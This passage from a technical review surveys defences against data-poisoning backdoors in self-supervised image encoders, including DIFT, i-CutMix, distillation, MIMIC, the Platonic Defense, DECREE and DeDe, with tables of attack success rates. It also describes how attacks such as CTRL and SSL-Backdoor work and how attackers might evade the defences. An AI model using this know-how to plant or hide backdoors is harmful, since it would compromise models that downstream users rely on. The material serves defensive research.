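The first term rewards distance between the features, and the second stops the vectors from growing without limit. The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents numerical problems. Ordinary training then continues on the remaining images. Without the pushing step, the CTRL attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR.

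The table shows CTRL's success rates at 1% poisoning. The two baselines come from *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (USENIX Security 2024), by Li and colleagues, who also invented CTRL. One baseline looks for dense clusters after training and retrains without them. The other also prunes the encoder, disabling suspicious parts of it.

| Dataset | Method | No defence | Filter and retrain | Filter, retrain and prune | DIFT |
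|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 99.0% | 47.4% | 13.1% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo | 97.8% | 51.9% | 14.6% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 98.4% | 52.4% | 27.7% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 96.2% | 74.7% | 35.3% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | MoCo | 95.9% | 65.6% | 29.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 96.0% | 63.0% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 49.1% | 37.1% | 19.2% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo | 67.1% | 48.8% | 27.7% | 5.2% |
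| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 53.8% | 41.6% | 22.3% | 3.6% |

By chance, a classifier with 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would assign about $13\%/9\approx1.4\%$ of images from other classes to the target class, so DIFT removed nearly the whole backdoor. The same calculation gives about 0.5% on ImageNet-100, where the attack success rate remained between 3.6% and 5.3%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2 points on the two CIFAR datasets and by about 3 to 4 on ImageNet-100, whose images were only 64 pixels wide. Zhu and colleagues also report that DIFT works against SSL-Backdoor and CorruptEncoder.

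Ten anchor images per class is a small requirement for CIFAR-10, where the classes are known. A web-scale collection has no list of its classes, so the defender may not be able to provide anchors for all of them. An ordinary image from a class without anchors could then look as isolated as a poisoned one.

The paper also includes a proof that poisoned images must cluster, but the proof adds little. It assumes that adding the trigger brings two images closer together by a factor $C\ge1$. CTRL adds the same pattern to both images, so their difference doesn't change and $C=1$. A second result assumes that the features of triggered images are closer together than those of clean ones, which is the clustering it is meant to explain. The measured separation between poisoned and clean images is much better evidence.

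### Changing what training does with the images

A defender can also leave the poisoned images in place and prevent training from linking the trigger to the target class. Localized cropping, the defence that stopped CorruptEncoder, takes both crops of an image from neighbouring regions, so the trigger and the object rarely end up in separate crops. It needs no clean data but moderately reduces accuracy.

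A cruder restriction is to require every crop to cover at least 80% of the image. This cut Noisy Alignment's success rate from 82.3% to 0.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 66.1% to 42.9%. Two crops that each cover 80% of an image share at least 60% of it, so the model can easily match them without learning much about the objects.

Neither restriction is a promising defence against SSL-Backdoor. The control experiment by Saha and colleagues suggests that their attack needs the square in both views, and two crops that overlap more would both contain it more often. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect could therefore stop one attack but help another.

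i-CutMix is an augmentation that pastes a random piece of one training image into another. The loss then treats the mixture as a partial match for both images, in proportion to the area each one covers. Tejankar and colleagues found that this weakened SSL-Backdoor considerably at 0.5% poisoning. The success rate fell from 42.0% to 7.4% with BYOL, from 14.2% to 2.5% with MoCo v2 and from 34.5% to 4.9% with MoCo-v3. Clean accuracy rose by about 5 points with both versions of MoCo and by half a point with BYOL. Adding PatchSearch brought the success rate below 1% in every case.

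In a test of why i-CutMix works, using MoCo-v3 with "Rottweiler" as the target, false positives fell from 1,412 to 268 with the full method and to 104 with the pasting alone, without the modified loss. Pasting a black box left 1,333 and pasting a box of random noise left 1,480, so the pasted material has to come from another image.

The team believes that the pieces i-CutMix pastes in from other images force the encoder to use the whole picture instead of a small region. When they pasted patches from clean photographs onto other images, training with i-CutMix reduced the number of images that changed cluster by 71% for BYOL and 45% for MoCo-v3. i-CutMix may also help because a pasted piece sometimes carries the trigger into an image of a different class, which would weaken the trigger's link with the target. The method adds almost no computation, but these tests covered only the coloured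 squares. The result may not carry over to composite images, because they are already mixtures of two pictures.

### Distilling a new encoder from the poisoned one

If pre-training has already finished, a defender can train a new encoder (the student) to imitate the poisoned one (the teacher), which is called distillation. Saha and colleagues did this with CompRess, a method originally meant for compressing large encoders. CompRess uses the teacher's features to measure how similar each image is to a set of other images, and trains the student to produce the same similarities. If all the images are clean, the student is never trained on the teacher's response to the trigger.

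The defender needs trusted images for this, but not labels. The table gives results for MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100 at 1% poisoning, with the PatchSearch result that Tejankar and colleagues added for comparison. The last two columns are for images with the trigger.

| Encoder | Trusted images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | – | 49.9% | 47.0% | 23 |
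| Poisoned | none | 50.1% | 31.8% | 1,683 |
| Distilled | 25% of dataset | 44.6% | 42.0% | 38 |
| Distilled | 10% of dataset | 38.3% | 35.7% | 45 |
| Distilled | 5% of dataset | 32.1% | 29.4% | 54 |
| PatchSearch | none | 49.4% | 45.9% | 50 |

A trusted set of 5% of the dataset, or about 6,400 images, was enough to remove almost the whole backdoor. Using more images mainly preserves accuracy. With the smallest set, the student was less accurate on triggered images than the poisoned encoder had been, which makes the repair hard to justify. A company that pre-trains on a billion photographs could perhaps use ImageNet as its trusted set, but the student might then lose what the teacher had learned from images unlike those in ImageNet.

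Distillation also can't remove a trigger that works without a backdoor, as BLTO's apparently does on CIFAR-10.

### Repair guided by mutual information

Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, developed a form of distillation, MIMIC, that needs fewer clean images. They used 2,000, or 4% of CIFAR-10. The student has the same architecture as the teacher but starts from random weights, so it inherits nothing directly. It minimises

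$$\mathcal{L}=L_0+\lambda_1L_1+\lambda_2L_2$$

where $L_0$ is the distance between the student's and the teacher's features, $L_1$ is an ordinary two-view loss on the clean images, and $L_2$ compares the two networks layer by layer. For each layer, the program makes a map of the image regions where the layer responds most strongly, and $L_2$ falls as the student's map becomes more like the teacher's.

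Not every layer counts equally. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The program estimates the mutual information $m_l$ between the output of layer $l$ and the teacher's final features on clean images, and gives the layer the weight

$$\beta_l=\alpha_0+\alpha_1\frac{m_l-\bar m}{\sigma_m}$$

Here $\bar m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation over all layers, and $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are constants. Han and colleagues give the highest weights to layers near the output because they believe these layers hold most of the useful knowledge. Without the weighted layer comparison, using only $L_0$ and $L_1$, the attack still had a 69% success rate against the repaired encoder.

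The paper proves that, in any network where each layer depends only on the one before, mutual information with the final features can't decrease from one layer to the next. This holds for both triggered and clean images, so the proof can't be used to find where the useful knowledge separates from the backdoor. In the paper's measurements, however, mutual information stayed close to zero for triggered images. This would happen if the encoder gave all triggered images nearly the same features, as BadEncoder does. Attacks that scatter triggered images among those of the target class might not produce such a gap between triggered and clean images.

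Han and colleagues compared MIMIC with seven other repairs, most designed for supervised models. Of these, NAD distils from a fine-tuned copy of the encoder, ANP disables neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes, and MEDIC, like MIMIC, trains a new network from random weights. All the methods used the same 2,000 clean images. The table gives averages over six combinations of pre-training and downstream data.

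| Repair | BadEncoder: accuracy | BadEncoder: success rate | SSL-Backdoor: accuracy | SSL-Backdoor: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 97.7% | 72.9% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 68.2% | 17.5% | 70.4% | 16.9% |
| NAD | 71.5% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 17.3% |
| ANP | 69.3% | 32.5% | 70.7% | 13.7% |
| MEDIC | 65.8% | 14.0% | 66.3% | 10.6% |
| MIMIC | 76.8% | 8.1% | 74.5% | 9.8% |

The attack success rates that remain after MIMIC are partly a measurement effect, because the team found that some untampered classifiers assign a similar share of triggered images to the target class. The claim that MIMIC does not reduce accuracy is only partly supported. With BadEncoder, average accuracy rose by 7 points on house numbers but fell by almost 3 points on the other downstream tasks. The evidence about clean encoders is also doubtful. The paper lists the same three accuracies (72.22%, 81.33% and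 75.32%) for a clean CIFAR-10 encoder processed by MIMIC and for one that MIMIC repaired after BadEncoder had altered it. At least one set is probably a copying error.

MIMIC still worked when a quarter of the supposedly clean images were poisoned. It also reduced the success rate of an attack designed to evade it from 33.3% to 11.9%. Every trigger in the main tests was a plain white square, so the results are little evidence of how well MIMIC handles faint patterns. BadEncoder requires the attacker to control training, so SSL-Backdoor is the only attack in the comparison that uses poisoned data alone.

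### The Platonic Defense: comparing encoders at test time

A customer may have no access to the training images or the encoder's weights. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by several of the researchers behind Noisy Alignment, describes a defence that needs neither. It compares the encoder's features for each incoming image with those from other encoders. The name comes from the hypothesis that large models trained separately come to represent the world in similar ways. If one encoder represents a picture as a truck while two others represent it as a cat, the first may have a backdoor.

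Encoders don't use the same coordinates, so their features can't be compared directly. The defender trains an additional network on clean images to convert the suspect encoder's features and those of $K$ reference encoders into comparable vectors $h_s$ and $h_1,\dots,h_K$. The score is

$$-E=\alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_s,h_k)+\beta$$

where training sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The network learns to produce a low energy $E$ when all the features come from one image and a high energy when they come from different images. At test time, high energy is a warning sign.

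A second version of the network repairs the features instead of only flagging them. During training, the program adds random noise to the suspect encoder's features $z$ for a clean image, and the network $D$ learns to recover them with help from the reference features $r_1,\dots,r_K$:

$$\min_D\ \mathbb{E}\left[w(\sigma)\,\|D(z+\sigma\varepsilon,r_1,\dots,r_K,\sigma)-z\|^2\right]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise, $\sigma$ its strength and $w(\sigma)$ a weight. At test time, the program applies this network over 20 steps, which moves the features towards values that agree with the references.

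Chen and colleagues used two public encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, as references and tested seven attacks on a vision transformer with the full ImageNet. On average, the attacks' success rate fell from 99.2% to 3.4%, and accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.6% to 66.5%. Accuracy on clean images increased slightly, to 77.5%. For two backdoors in CLIP, the attack success rate fell to 0% and accuracy on triggered images reached 54.8%.

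The team implemented attacks including SSL-Backdoor, CTRL, BLTO, CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment by further training finished encoders on small poisoned sets, with an extra loss that preserved the encoders' ordinary features. This gives the attacker control of training, so these were not data-only attacks. It also explains why even attacks that usually do much worse had success rates near 100%. The backdoors may have been stronger than real data-only ones, but they may also have separated triggered images from clean ones more sharply.

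The paper's mathematical guarantee has a similar limit. It applies to the energy gap between matching features and features from two randomly paired images, which is at least as large as the mutual information between the suspect and reference features. A backdoored image resembles a random pair only if the trigger replaces most of its original features.

The main requirement is a set of encoders the customer can trust. In a separate test with four references, the team assumed an attacker who could corrupt some of them as well. When only one was corrupted, the attack's success rate stayed at 0% for three of the four, but corrupting SigLIP 2 raised it to 25.7% and reduced clean accuracy from 62.5% to 32.7%. With all four corrupted, the attack always succeeded. A single attack could corrupt all four, because encoders that learn from the same web images might acquire the same backdoor.

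A customer who trusts DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 could also build the classifier on one of them and discard the suspect encoder. Repairing the suspect encoder is most useful when it has learned features the reference encoders lack, such as those needed to read medical scans, but the references might then be unreliable for checking those features. Comparing a classifier built on the repaired encoder with one built directly on the references would show how much the suspect encoder still contributes.

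### DECREE and DeDe: detecting without repairing

DECREE, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2023, examines the encoder. It searches for a small pattern that gives many different images nearly the same features when added to them. The search requires neither labels nor the target class. A backdoored encoder should need a much smaller and less conspicuous pattern than a clean one. The training-control attack DRUPE should weaken this signal because it spreads out the features of triggered images.

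The pattern DECREE finds may not be the attacker's trigger. When Han and colleagues used DECREE's patterns to retrain poisoned encoders, SSL-Backdoor's average success rate fell to 14.7%, but BadEncoder's remained at 78.1%. They attribute this to the quality of the recovered patterns. DECREE also keeps the encoder fixed while searching, so it produces one pattern and doesn't check whether another would work after the repair.

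DeDe, by Hou, Li and Yao, checks individual images. The defender trains a decoder on clean images to fill in the hidden parts of a picture from its visible parts and the encoder's features. If a trigger causes the encoder to give a picture of a cat the features of a truck, those features conflict with the visible parts, and the decoder reconstructs the picture badly. DeDe therefore flags images with large reconstruction errors as suspicious. It needs an additional set of clean images and must run the decoder on every image it checks.

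Both detectors have performed worse on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10. Larger images may be part of the reason. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image has 49 times as many values as a 32-by-32 one, so the search for a pattern is harder and the decoder has more to reconstruct.

In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, DeDe also did poorly on the full ImageNet, reducing attack success only by giving up most of the clean accuracy. They then tried to turn it into a repair method by adjusting a triggered image's features until the reconstruction error fell. With BadEncoder, strong adjustments cut the success rate to zero but didn't restore the original picture's features, and the classifier never labelled more than 0.2% of the triggered images correctly.

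### Does entanglement make these backdoors harder to remove?

Li and colleagues (2024) argue that these failures have a common cause. In a supervised attack, the network learns the ordinary task and the backdoor more or less independently. Many defences look for this separation in the features, the neurons or how quickly the network learns each image.

In contrastive training, the backdoor depends on the overlap measured in the CTRL experiments, so the network learns the backdoor and its normal task together. Li and colleagues call the two tasks intertwined and conclude that defences for supervised models are often inadequate here and hard to adapt. Removing the parts of the network that respond to the trigger may also remove some that recognise the target class, such as trucks, and a filter may fail to find the poisoned images if it relies on them forming a separate group.

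Defences are hard to transfer to self-supervised learning partly because the data has no labels, which is a more basic problem than entangled features. Activation Clustering, for example, splits each class into two groups and treats a very uneven split as a sign of poison, which it cannot do without knowing the classes. PatchSearch avoids this problem by using clusters in place of classes.

The MIMIC comparison is evidence against a strong version of the argument. Simple fine-tuning lowered SSL-Backdoor's success rate from 50.7% to 16.9%, and ANP lowered it to 13.7% while reducing accuracy by about 2 points. Even untampered classifiers sometimes assign 10% to 20% of these triggered images to the target class, so little of the backdoor may have remained. Defences from supervised learning can evidently work against a white-square trigger on small images. They reduced accuracy more against BadEncoder,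 but that attack writes the backdoor directly into the weights, so it tests the argument less well.

DIFT is the more important challenge because it worked against CTRL, a data-only attack without a visible patch. It finds poisoned images far from every class, which should be impossible if their features overlap with the target class's. The strength of the trigger may explain this. In the original CTRL experiments, very strong triggers moved images containing them away from the target class in feature space, though the attack still succeeded over part of that range. Zhu and colleagues report a trigger magnitude of 100, while the original experiments used 50 in the poisoned images, so DIFT may have faced poisoned images that were easier to separate than usual.

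The simpler density filter left attack success rates between 37% and 75%, which also suggests that poisoned images are only partly separated from clean ones. An attacker who knows about DIFT could use a weaker pattern in the training images and a stronger one at test time, as CTRL already allows. This would move the poisoned images closer to ordinary images of the target class, but it might also weaken the backdoor. Running DIFT on encoders poisoned with pattern magnitudes from 25 to 100 would show whether any magnitude hides the poison while keeping the attack effective.
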